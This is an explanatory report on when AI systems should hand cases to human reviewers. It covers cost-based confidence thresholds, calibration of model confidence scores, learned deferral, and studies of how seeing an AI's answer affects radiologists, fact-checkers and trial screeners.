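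The savings are also hard to see in Klarna's accounts. Siemiatkowski said in November 2025 that the AI had saved $60 million, but customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of that year, up from $42 million a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026 they cost $58 million, up from $51 million a year earlier, according to Klarna (2026).

Klarna's growth explains much of the increase in its service and operations costs. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports 8% more active customers and an 18% higher value of purchases than a year earlier. The costs therefore rose by about 5% per customer but fell by about 3% per dollar of purchases. These figures don't disprove the claimed saving, because the costs include more than support and might have grown faster without AI. But a company that makes a similar change may not see its support bill shrink.

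In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank canceled the cuts and admitted that it hadn't properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. A bot can answer thousands of calls while the total number keeps growing, so it is safer to cut jobs only after the hours of human work have fallen and stayed down through a busy period.

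## Setting the confidence level at which a case goes to a person

A support bot that passes low-confidence questions to a person needs a confidence threshold, and so does a platform that sends doubtful posts to reviewers. The best threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost and on how often the reviewers are wrong, but organizations often pick a round number such as 90%.

### The basic rule

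C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer when the expected loss from an error is higher than the loss from declining. If declining means asking a person, the loss from declining has to include the person's mistakes.

Let *p* be the AI's confidence (the probability that its answer is right), *C* the cost of an error, *r* the cost of a review, and *h* the share of such cases that reviewers get wrong.

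cost if the AI decides = (1 − p) × C

cost if a person decides = r + h × C

The case should go to a person if the first cost is higher than the second, which means:

p < 1 − h − r/C

If an error costs $50, a review costs $2 and people err on 6% of cases, the threshold is 1 − 0.06 − 2/50 = 0.90. At a confidence of 0.85, the expected cost of an AI error is $7.50, while a review costs $5 including the reviewer's expected errors, so a person should decide. At 0.95, the expected cost of an AI error falls to $2.50, so the AI should decide.

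The human error rate has to be measured on the doubtful cases, because those are the ones people will review. If people err on 20% of them, the threshold falls to 0.76. An organization that uses its reviewers' average error rate will therefore send them too many cases. The rate also depends on whether reviewers see the AI's answer, so it should be measured under their actual working conditions.

The threshold never rises above 1 − *h*, however much an error costs. If reviewers are right 94% of the time on some type of case, giving them cases on which the AI is 95% sure adds errors. If an error costs only $4, the threshold is 0.44, and no yes-or-no case is worth reviewing because the AI's confidence in the more likely of two answers is never below 0.50.

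### When misses and false alarms cost different amounts

For a platform, leaving up a real threat is usually worse than removing a joke. Let *q* be the chance that a post breaks the rules, *M* the harm from a miss, and *F* the harm from a wrongful removal. Reviewers miss a share *m* of the violations they review and remove a share *f* of the harmless posts.

cost of leaving the post up = q × M

cost of removing it = (1 − q) × F

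cost of a review = r + q × m × M + (1 − q) × f × F

A review is worthwhile if it costs less than either automatic action. That gives two thresholds:

lower threshold = (r + f × F) / ((1 − m) × M + f × F)

upper threshold = ((1 − f) × F − r) / ((1 − f) × F + m × M)

Suppose a miss costs $200, a review costs $2, and reviewers miss 10% of violations and wrongly remove 5% of harmless posts.

| Cost of a wrongful removal | Leave up without review | Remove without review |
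| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 | Below 1.7% | Above 44% |
| $100 | Below 3.8% | Above 81% |
| $200 | Below 6.3% | Above 90% |

With the middle prices, the football comment that the AI scored at 0.7 goes to a reviewer. If a wrongful removal were priced at $20, the platform would delete the comment automatically, along with many posts that are probably harmless. A manager who finds that unacceptable has set that price too low.

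One can also work backwards from a policy to the costs it implies. Pearson's (2024) thesis on fraudulent bank account applications, *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, sets a 5% cap on the share of honest applicants whom the AI flags. His model reached the cap at a score of 0.0526. If nobody reviews the cases, the best threshold *t* satisfies *F*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which is about 0.056 here. The cap therefore implies that turning away an honest applicant costs the bank about one-eighteenth as much as accepting a fraudster.

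Separate thresholds for each class can also help when the AI's probabilities contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold, is no longer optimal in that case, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with per-class thresholds.

### Error against coverage

A team can test possible thresholds by taking labelled cases that the AI wasn't trained on, sorting them by confidence, and counting the errors above each threshold. Plotting the error rate against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve. The table shows four points on such a curve for 10,000 cases, again assuming that an error costs $50 and a review costs $2.

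| Threshold | Coverage | AI's errors | AI's error rate | Total cost if people err on 6% | Total cost if people err on 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 50% | 50 | 1.0% | $27,500 | $62,500 |
| 0.90 | 75% | 175 | 2.3% | $21,250 | $38,750 |
| 0.76 | 90% | 415 | 4.6% | $25,750 | $32,750 |
| None | 100% | 765 | 7.7% | $38,250 | $38,250 |

The formula gives the cheapest thresholds, 0.90 and 0.76. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes two alternatives that don't require prices. One is to cap the AI's error rate and automate as many cases as the cap allows, and the other is to fix the share of cases the AI handles (the coverage) and minimize errors.

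A cap on the average error rate can be misleading, though. When the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.76, the AI gains 1,500 cases and errs on 240 of them, a rate of 16%. Reviewers, who err on 6% of cases, would have made only 90 errors on them. Yet the AI's average error rate across all its cases at 0.76 is 4.6%, which is lower than the reviewers' rate.

The curve also shows whether the confidence score is useful. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested several scores on 101,442 eye photographs, some of which showed glaucoma. With most scores, the AI became more accurate on its remaining images as more of the doubtful ones went to people. With one common score it became less accurate, because people were getting images that the AI was more likely to classify correctly than the ones it kept. In some cases, a tiny change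 in the threshold sent every image to a person.

A better confidence score lets people review fewer cases for the same accuracy. In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained several copies of a model and a small extra model that uses the copies' average confidence and disagreement to predict whether they are wrong. On one set of brain scans, this method referred 5.6% of scans to people, compared with 10.2% for average confidence alone, and accuracy on the rest stayed at 98%. Some of their other test sets were tiny, and the reported percentages suggest that one had only 30 scans.

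### Mammograms that the AI is certain about

Verboom and colleagues tested this idea on real patients' scans with the Dutch screening variant that uses the AI's uncertainty as well as its risk score (*Radiology*, 2025; summarized in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, 2025). Using 41,469 past screening exams from Utrecht, they set the thresholds on half of the women and tested those thresholds on the other half.

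The AI gave each exam a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty. It was certain about 38% of exams and decided those alone, either giving a normal result or calling the woman back. Two radiologists read the rest. The combined process found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, and called back 23.7 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9.

The uncertainty measure picked out exams that the AI read well. Among exams where the AI was certain, it had a 96% chance of scoring a random exam with cancer above a random exam without it. Among exams where it was uncertain, the chance was 87%. Guessing would give 50%. One cancer that radiologists had found would have been missed because the AI was certain the exam was normal. The first of the two radiologists had also judged that exam normal.

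The difference in detection is only about two cancers in the roughly 20,700 test exams, so the study can't rule out a somewhat larger loss. Like other simulations on old scans, it can't show how radiologists would read if they got only the uncertain exams, which came disproportionately from younger women with dense breasts. Nobody measured reading time, which would fall by less than 38% if uncertain exams take longer to read. AJMC (2025) quotes Verboom's warning that the numbers won't apply directly to countries such as the US, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

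About 19% of callbacks would have come from the AI alone, but most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests radiologists could also review the AI's callbacks. That would add only about 4.5 exams per 1,000 to their workload, while the AI would still remove 376.

### Checking and repairing calibration

The threshold formula only works if a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right. To check this, a team can group labelled cases by score and compare each group's average score with its share of right answers. The average gap, weighted by group size, is called the expected calibration error.

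The accuracy of scores matters less far from the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The team should therefore label extra cases near the threshold. Even with 200 cases scored around 0.90, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

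If the scores are consistently too high, temperature scaling may correct them. It converts each score to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by a constant fitted to labelled cases, and converts the result back to a probability. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. A threshold of 0.90 on the corrected scale is the same as 0.988 on the original one, so the team could change the threshold instead of the scores. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases, but it needs more labelled cases.

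Neither repair makes the scores better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since both keep the cases ranked in essentially the same order. But either repair can change how many cases go to people. In one of Nguyen Hong and colleagues' tests, isotonic regression left the quality of the ranking unchanged, but the share of scans sent to people rose from 4.6% to 61.4%. A team that recalibrates its AI has to check coverage again before using the new scores.

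A threshold can also affect social groups differently. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite research showing that when an AI declines its least certain cases, its average accuracy can improve while the gap between groups widens.

### Getting a confidence score from a language model

A language model produces text, so an organization has to decide how to get a confidence score from it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods and sorts them into three families:

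- **Token probabilities.** The model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. The average over the answer serves as the confidence.
- **Stated confidence.** The prompt asks the model how sure it is, for example from 0 to 100. A variant asks whether the answer is true or false and uses the probability of the word "true".
- **Agreement.** The model answers the same question several times, and the confidence is the share of answers that match. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses ten answers.

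Studies disagree about which measure of confidence is best, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason. They measured the token probabilities of answers from five small open models, placing the same answers after different prompts. Right answers had higher token probabilities than wrong ones 76% of the time after the prompt that had produced the answer, but only 57% of the time after the bare question. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, so either method could look better depending on the prompt used to measure token probabilities. Most of the difference between prompts came from the wording of the instruction. A team that rewrites its prompt should therefore set its threshold again.

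Neither score was close to calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 31 percentage points for token probabilities and 43 for stated confidence. The true-or-false variant may be little better. For one small model on science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a gap of 32 to 34 points, compared with 38 for token probabilities.

Stated confidence may also hardly vary, and a threshold cannot separate cases that have the same score. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

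Measuring agreement across ten answers takes ten times as much computation as getting one answer. The score also moves in steps of ten percentage points, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.98. A model that has misunderstood a refund policy may also give the same wrong answer every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a hybrid method that takes the most common answer and averages the confidence stated with it. Special training reduced the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. With an error of 18 points, a score of 0.90 could mean an accuracy of 0.72.

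Most of this evidence comes from small open models, though Kim and Kang saw the same sensitivity to the prompt in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The strongest current models may do better. An organization can test its own model by running it with the real prompt on a few hundred labelled cases, recording every confidence score the vendor makes available, and drawing a risk-coverage curve for each score. It can then calibrate the score with the best curve.

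### When reviewers have time for only 1,000 cases

The basic rule may send more cases to people than they can handle. The obvious solution is to review the cases with the lowest confidence, but those may be the ones on which people do badly too. It is better to rank cases by how much a review is expected to save:

benefit of a review = (1 − p − h) × C − r

Suppose an insurer gets 1,000 claims of each of these types a day, and its staff can review 1,000 in total.

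| Type of claim | AI's confidence | People's error rate | Cost of an error | Benefit of a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegible documents | 0.60 | 35% | $50 | $0.50 |
| Ordinary doubtful claims | 0.80 | 5% | $50 | $5.50 |
| Large claims | 0.95 | 2% | $1,000 | $28 |

Reviewing the claims with the lowest confidence saves $500 a day, while reviewing the large claims saves $28,000. If some reviews take longer than others, the insurer should rank claims by benefit per minute.

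A system that has to route each case as it arrives can't rank the whole day's cases first, but it can use a higher price for reviews. If reviewing the last case that fits into a typical day saves $9 more than the $2 the review costs, any other case should be reviewed only if that would save at least $11. Using $11 for *r* in the first example lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.72.

With several reviewers, the best person for a case may be needed elsewhere. Suppose one analyst correctly judges 95% of card fraud cases and 90% of identity fraud cases, a second correctly judges 94% and 70%, and each can take 100 cases. With 100 cases of each type, giving the first analyst card fraud, her better subject, and the second identity fraud produces 165 right answers (95 + 70). Giving the second analyst card fraud and the first identity fraud produces 184 (94 + 90).

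In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) use software to solve this problem for a batch of cases at once. In simulations with nine fraud analysts, their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with the alternatives.

### Predicting who will be right

Alves and colleagues' method is a form of learned deferral, in which a model learns to predict whether the AI or a particular person will be right about a case. A simple version has four steps:

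1. The team trains the AI on labelled cases as usual.
2. It collects past cases for which it knows both the reviewer's answer and the truth.
3. A second model learns from these to predict how likely the reviewer is to be right about a new case.
4. The case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right, after allowing for the cost of a review.

Madras and colleagues proposed learned deferral in 2018 because rules based only on the AI's confidence don't account for how well the person does. They trained the AI and the deferral rule together to minimize a quantity that included human errors. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag showed that minimizing this quantity doesn't reliably lead to the best rule, even with unlimited data. They replaced it with one that treats "send to a person" as one more answer the AI can give.

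Training the two together lets the AI specialize in the cases it will keep. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that specialization can matter a great deal when a person chooses what to hand to an AI. For example, if customers never let a booking agent arrange business travel, its designer can let it get worse at business trips to make it better at holidays. But Alves and colleagues warn that specialization is risky when staffing varies. If reviewers are off sick, the AI has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

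A shortage of human labels is another obstacle. Many methods for teams require every person to answer every training case, so nine analysts and 20,000 cases would mean 180,000 answers. The method from Alves and colleagues requires only one answer per case, because a single model learns from the whole team's answers and takes the analyst's identity as an input.

Changing data is harder to deal with, because a model that predicts who will be right can be wrong about new kinds of case. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should switch rules when the data changes. In one of their methods, a model estimates how common cases like the new one were in the training data. Unfamiliar cases go straight to people, and learned deferral assigns the rest.

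In his thesis, Pearson tested this on artificial bank applications with simulated experts. He altered 20% of the test cases at random to imitate changing data. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 cases when five experts handled 40% of cases, with an accepted fraudster counted as 1.

| Rule | Only categories altered | Everything heavily altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment | 5.31 | 6.08 |
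| Unfamiliar cases to people, the rest to the AI | 5.23 | 5.75 |
| Learned deferral | 5.07 | 5.89 |
| Unfamiliar cases to people, learned deferral for the rest | 4.81 | 4.83 |

Learned deferral did better than the simpler rule when the data changed little and worse when it changed a lot, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The pattern was similar across 500 scenarios, where learned deferral won about 94% of the time with mild changes and at least 40% of cases going to people, but lost about 78% of the time with stronger changes. These figures are better evidence about which rule to prefer than about how much a bank would save, because the applications, experts and changes were all artificial.

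Wundram and Baumgartner's results on eye photographs are less favorable to learned deferral. One of the two methods they tried mostly sent images with glaucoma to people, whether or not the AI would have got them right. Both methods were hard to control because small changes in the cost setting greatly changed how many images went to people. For most organizations, it makes sense to start with a calibrated confidence threshold and consider learned deferral once they have thousands of recorded human decisions and fairly stable data. As a further safeguard, Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, suggest flagging cases where the deferral model is uncertain who should handle them.

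### How thresholds fail

| Failure | Signs |
| --- | --- |
| Confident errors | In an audit sample, clearly more than 5% of cases scored 95% are wrong, or the errors share a topic or file type |
| Drift (gradual change in the cases) | The share of cases going to people rises or falls for no known reason, or reviewers overrule the AI more often at the same score |
| A threshold copied from a vendor | Coverage or errors differ from the vendor's figures, and nobody can say which costs the number assumes |
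| An overflowing queue | Waiting times grow, reviewers spend less time on each case, or cases expire unread |

As with a filter's discard pile, only a random sample reveals confident errors.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* gives example thresholds of 98% for a self-driving car's lane changes and 90% for approving transactions, but warns that choosing a threshold takes care and expertise. Under the basic rule, 90% is right only if the human error rate and the relative cost of a review (*r*/*C*) add up to 10%. If an error costs $10 instead of $50, the threshold should be 74%.

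Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if it sends people more cases than they can read. In the example with 10,000 cases, a threshold of 0.90 sends 2,500 to people. If they can read only 1,000 and the AI's answer stands for the rest after a deadline, the AI decides 1,500 doubtful cases, chosen by their position in the queue. It would be better to choose those cases by expected benefit. Attackers may also cause an overload on purpose. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists overloading the human experts among the ways to attack such a system.

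### Cases that should go to a person whatever the confidence

Confidence scores are least reliable for cases unlike anything in the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, which fall between two answers, from novel ones. An ambiguous case usually gets a low score, but a novel one can get a high score. When Wundram and Baumgartner tried their models on photographs from a camera that hadn't taken any of the training images, none was accurate enough to be worth testing further. A separate rule should therefore catch novel cases before anyone looks at the score. For example, if a patient is younger than everyone in the training data, a hospital can send the case to a doctor.

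When a mistake would be catastrophic, the organization may be unable to verify that the AI is reliable enough. By the rule of three, showing that the AI errs on fewer than one case in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labelled cases with no errors, and few organizations have that many examples of a rare emergency.

Some doubts involve judgments that a score can't measure. Real World Data Science's *Beyond Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who suspects that a patient is being abused at home. An AI might correctly put the chance of abuse at 30%, but the doctor still has to decide how to raise the subject and judge whether doing so could endanger the patient.

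The law or the organization's own promises may also require a person to handle a case, such as when a customer asks for one. Finally, the audit sample has to include cases where the AI's confidence is high, or the organization can't tell when its threshold has stopped working.

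## Deciding what reviewers see of the AI's answer, and when

A threshold determines which cases reach a person, but the organization still has to decide how much of the AI's answer that person sees. For the football comment that the AI scored at 0.7, there are several options:

| Option | What the reviewer sees | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI answer | Only the comment | The reviewer can't use what the AI has picked up |
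| Answer at once | The comment and the 0.7 together | The reviewer may follow the AI when it is wrong |
| Answer after a first judgment | The 0.7, but only after recording "allowed" or "violation" | The reviewer may ignore the AI when it is right |
| Coarse signal | "Uncertain" instead of 0.7 | A score of 0.45 may look the same |
| Answer on some cases only | The 0.7 if the system expects it to help | The reviewer has to guess why other cases have no score |

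A system may withhold advice for many reasons, including uncertainty, task difficulty and user characteristics, according to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026). A reviewer who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether a missing score means the case is easy or the AI is very uncertain.

### Before or after a first judgment

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether radiologists should see an AI's answers from the start or only after recording their own. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The AI gave each finding a confidence score, and a red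 triangle marked findings that scored at least 60%. The study counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the X-ray earlier had reported it.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
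| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Seeing the AI's answer right away made radiologists agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because only 7% of the findings were present.

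The AI's influence is easier to see in findings that scored just below or just above 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI at once reported 20% of findings scoring 55% to 59% and 48% of those scoring 60% to 65%. In the other group, the share rose only from 25% to 40%. The red triangle itself therefore seems to have swayed radiologists. It had little effect on findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because radiologists looked harder for those.

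The radiologists who answered first barely used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of those that differed from the AI's. Many of these differing answers were wrong. The AI was right on 94% of findings and this group on 90%, and they disagreed on 11%, so the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements.

Answering first didn't take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. The radiologists also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

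People sometimes change their answers after seeing the AI's. In PRAIM, the German breast screening study, radiologists did so for 48% of the women whose scans triggered an alert after a normal reading. The veterinary radiologists added only about 10% of the flagged findings they had initially left out. PRAIM's alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of women and pointed to a possible cancer, while the dog X-rays had three or four red triangles each, often for minor findings. Greater reliability doesn't explain the difference, since only about 9% of PRAIM's alerts led to a cancer diagnosis after a changed answer, whereas about half of the triangles were correct. An organization that wants people to reconsider their answers should probably interrupt them rarely, and only when a miss would be serious.

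Results from other tasks are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment with lay people in which answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced reliance on wrong advice, one in which it slightly improved predictions, and one that found no effect. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries more strongly influenced people's attitudes and intention to buy when they came before other users' reviews than when they came after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Suggested answers also swayed people who were labeling data in Shi and colleagues' study.

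The AI's answer can also stop people from admitting doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake answered "I don't know" about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the figure with advice rose only to 7%. If a workflow relies on reviewers to pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, it may help to have them mark a case as doubtful before the AI's answer appears.

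Time pressure also increases the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved about halfway from their first estimates toward the AI's. If an expert first estimated 20% and the AI 40%, the final answer would be about 30%. The experts moved further when they had to hurry. They may have been swayed more than the veterinary radiologists because they could adjust an estimate slightly, whereas changing "absent" to "present" means admitting a mistake.

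### Comparing assisted people with the AI alone

Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for deciding which cases to automate and what to show the people who handle the rest, and tested it on fact-checking.

Let *x* be the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement is true. If *x* is calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.24, for example, it calls the statement false and is right 76% of the time. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person gives the right answer after seeing *x*. The AI should decide alone if:

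max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

This is the cost-based threshold with free reviews and equally serious errors, but with the human error rate measured at each value of *x*.

In the first stage of the experiment, in July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. They could search the web and also saw an assessment by GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and their chance of winning another $20 increased with their accuracy.

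Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. The average hides large differences between statements:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the estimate is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it was unsure and worse when it was confident. The two performed equally well at AI scores of 0.33 and 0.69, so the best policy is to automate cases that score below 0.33 or above 0.69 and give people the rest.

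To estimate *V*(*x*), an organization needs cases for which it knows the AI's score, the answer of a person who saw that score, and the correct answer. With 200 cases around each score, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 12-point advantage people had at a score of 50%, but not the AI's two-point advantage at 81%.

### Testing the predictions

The researchers used *V*(*x*) to predict how accurate several policies would be, including ones they hadn't yet tried. In September 2024, they tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy, in random order.

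| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People who see one of three coarse signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | Not a separate test |
| Automation, with people seeing the AI's estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automation, with people working unassisted on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

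The predictions were all within about 1.6 percentage points of the measured results, and the policies that included automation did best, as expected. The method was less accurate about how much the AI would help people who judge everything themselves, predicting a gain of 6.2 points when the measured gain was 3.5. One likely reason is that statements where the AI's confidence is high are also slightly easier for people, so unassisted people did better than predicted.

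Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the others added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. An estimate near 50% gives a person little information. People also spent less time without assistance, averaging 16 seconds per statement, including automated ones, compared with 20 with assistance. This was partly because the unassisted version automated slightly more statements. When people judged every statement with AI assistance, they averaged almost 45 seconds.

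"Unassisted" participants still knew that 57% of the statements left to them after automation were true. For a policy that automates only statements the AI rates above 0.58, the researchers predict that people will be right 65.3% of the time if they know what kind of statements remain, and 61.2% if they judge as though they had the original mix. An organization that changes its threshold should therefore tell reviewers how common violations are in their new queue.

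A more elaborate combination wouldn't have helped much. The researchers built a statistical rule that used both the AI's estimate and the probability each person entered after seeing it. Its accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 74.9% for automation with assistance.

### Why people did worse than the AI

A person who used the AI's estimate perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because they could copy its answer whenever they had nothing better. Participants did worse mainly because they overrated their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated certainly false and 16% of those they rated certainly true. The researchers calculate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

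Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. But the accuracy of people's own information hardly changed, except on statements the AI rated as probably false (below 25%), where it fell by 2.7 points.

Radiologists in an earlier study, by Agarwal and other colleagues, made a different mistake. They judged their own information about right but gave too little weight to the AI. The researchers compare the two groups with a formula in which *s* is the person's own estimate and *p* the final one:

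log-odds(p) = b × log-odds(x) + c × log-odds(s)

If the two sources are independent and each is calibrated against even odds, both weights should be 1. The table shows how each group would treat an estimate of 80% if the other source were neutral.

| | Weight on the AI (b) | An AI estimate of 80% counts as | Weight on own information (c) | An own estimate of 80% counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
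| Lay fact-checkers | 0.8 | 75% | 1.6 | 90% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 59% | 0.87 | 77% |

The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, since the tasks differed too. Still, an organization should find out which mistake its reviewers make before trying to correct it. The radiologists didn't overestimate themselves, so telling them to doubt themselves more wouldn't correct their mistake.

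### Coarse and exaggerated signals

Whether to show the exact estimate or something coarser depends on the shape of *V*(*x*). Suppose the AI gives half of the statements a 24% chance of being true and the other half an 81% chance. People who see these estimates judge 73% of the first group and 79% of the second correctly, or 76% overall. If the software shows the same signal for both groups, people know only that about 52% of the statements are true, and their accuracy falls to about 63%. Hiding the difference lowers accuracy because *V*(*x*) is convex, meaning it curves upward toward both ends.

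Merging nearby estimates reduces accuracy much less. For the coarse signals, the researchers split the estimates into three groups, at 40% and 68%, and showed people only the average of each group: 24%, 57% or 81%. People were about as accurate as with the exact estimates. A platform could therefore use three categories, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", with little loss of accuracy. But participants saw numbers, so the experiment didn't test whether words or colors would influence them differently.

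Coarse signals can work better than exact ones if exact ones lead people to put in less effort. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort with a more precise AI and were more accurate with a less precise one. They also cite a study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which a yes-or-no recommendation worked better than the exact estimate. In that study, though, people had no information that the AI lacked, so the AI alone would have done better than people did with either signal.

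Exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people follow it is less promising. In the fact-checking task, the best exaggeration would show 100% for every estimate of 75% or more and 0% for every estimate of 32% or less. If people believed these numbers, their accuracy would rise to 74.7%. Once they learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below what they achieved with unaltered estimates.

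### What changes with a better AI

The researchers later replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web, and recalculated the best policy without testing new participants. The share of statements worth sending to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%. The gain over full automation fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4, because most of the statements still worth sending lay near the edges of the range, where people are barely better than the AI.

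In a stream of 10,000 statements, people working with GPT-4o would judge 4,550 to get 230 more right, or about 20 judgments for each additional right answer. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they would judge 1,390 to get 40 more right, or about 35 judgments for each. People averaged 47 seconds per statement in the first stage, so each additional right answer with GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 27 minutes of work. Full automation is the better choice unless a right answer is worth that much work.

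The calculation assumes that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. They might trust a newer model more. The statements that a better AI still gets wrong may also be harder for people, so people might add even less. But specialists might add more than these participants, who had no special training. The statements were politically neutral, so participants had little reason to resist an answer. Participants also learned the truth after each judgment, which rarely happens at work.

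### Screening patients' records for clinical trials

AI assistance did help in a randomized study of screening patients for cancer trials, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Before a hospital can offer patients a place in a trial, research staff must check their records against the trial's criteria. *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, by Loaiza-Bonilla and Beg, reports that two research coordinators reviewed the records of 356 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, either alone or with an AI that highlighted relevant passages. Accuracy was 76.1% with the AI and 71.5% without it.

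The benefit depended on the criterion. Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that accuracy on biomarkers (test results that show which treatments may work) rose from 81% to 91%. But the AI made the coordinators less accurate on performance status, a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. They showed automation bias on some criteria, following the AI where it was badly wrong. On others, they distrusted it when it was right and did worse than the AI alone.

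Reviews took about 37 minutes with or without the AI. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, an interim analysis of the first 74 records, had reported a median of 34 minutes with AI and 44 without. That difference disappeared in the full study, so a short pilot is a poor basis for planning a hospital's staffing. Parikh believes the coordinators searched faster with the AI but used the time saved to check its work.

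People did better with AI than without it in both this study and the fact-checking experiment, by 4.6 and 3.5 points, although the two seem at first to contradict each other. The main difference is how accurate the AI was by itself. In fact-checking, it beat unassisted people, so automating some cases was an attractive alternative. In the hospital study, the AI was less accurate than the coordinators, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. In the interim analysis, it scored 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for people alone.

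An AI that is worse than people overall can still help them if it finds evidence they can check. A biomarker result may be hard to find in a long record but easy to confirm once the AI points to it. Performance status often requires more judgment, and a highlighted passage may make a wrong answer look well supported. The fact-checkers saw only a probability, without any evidence they could check.

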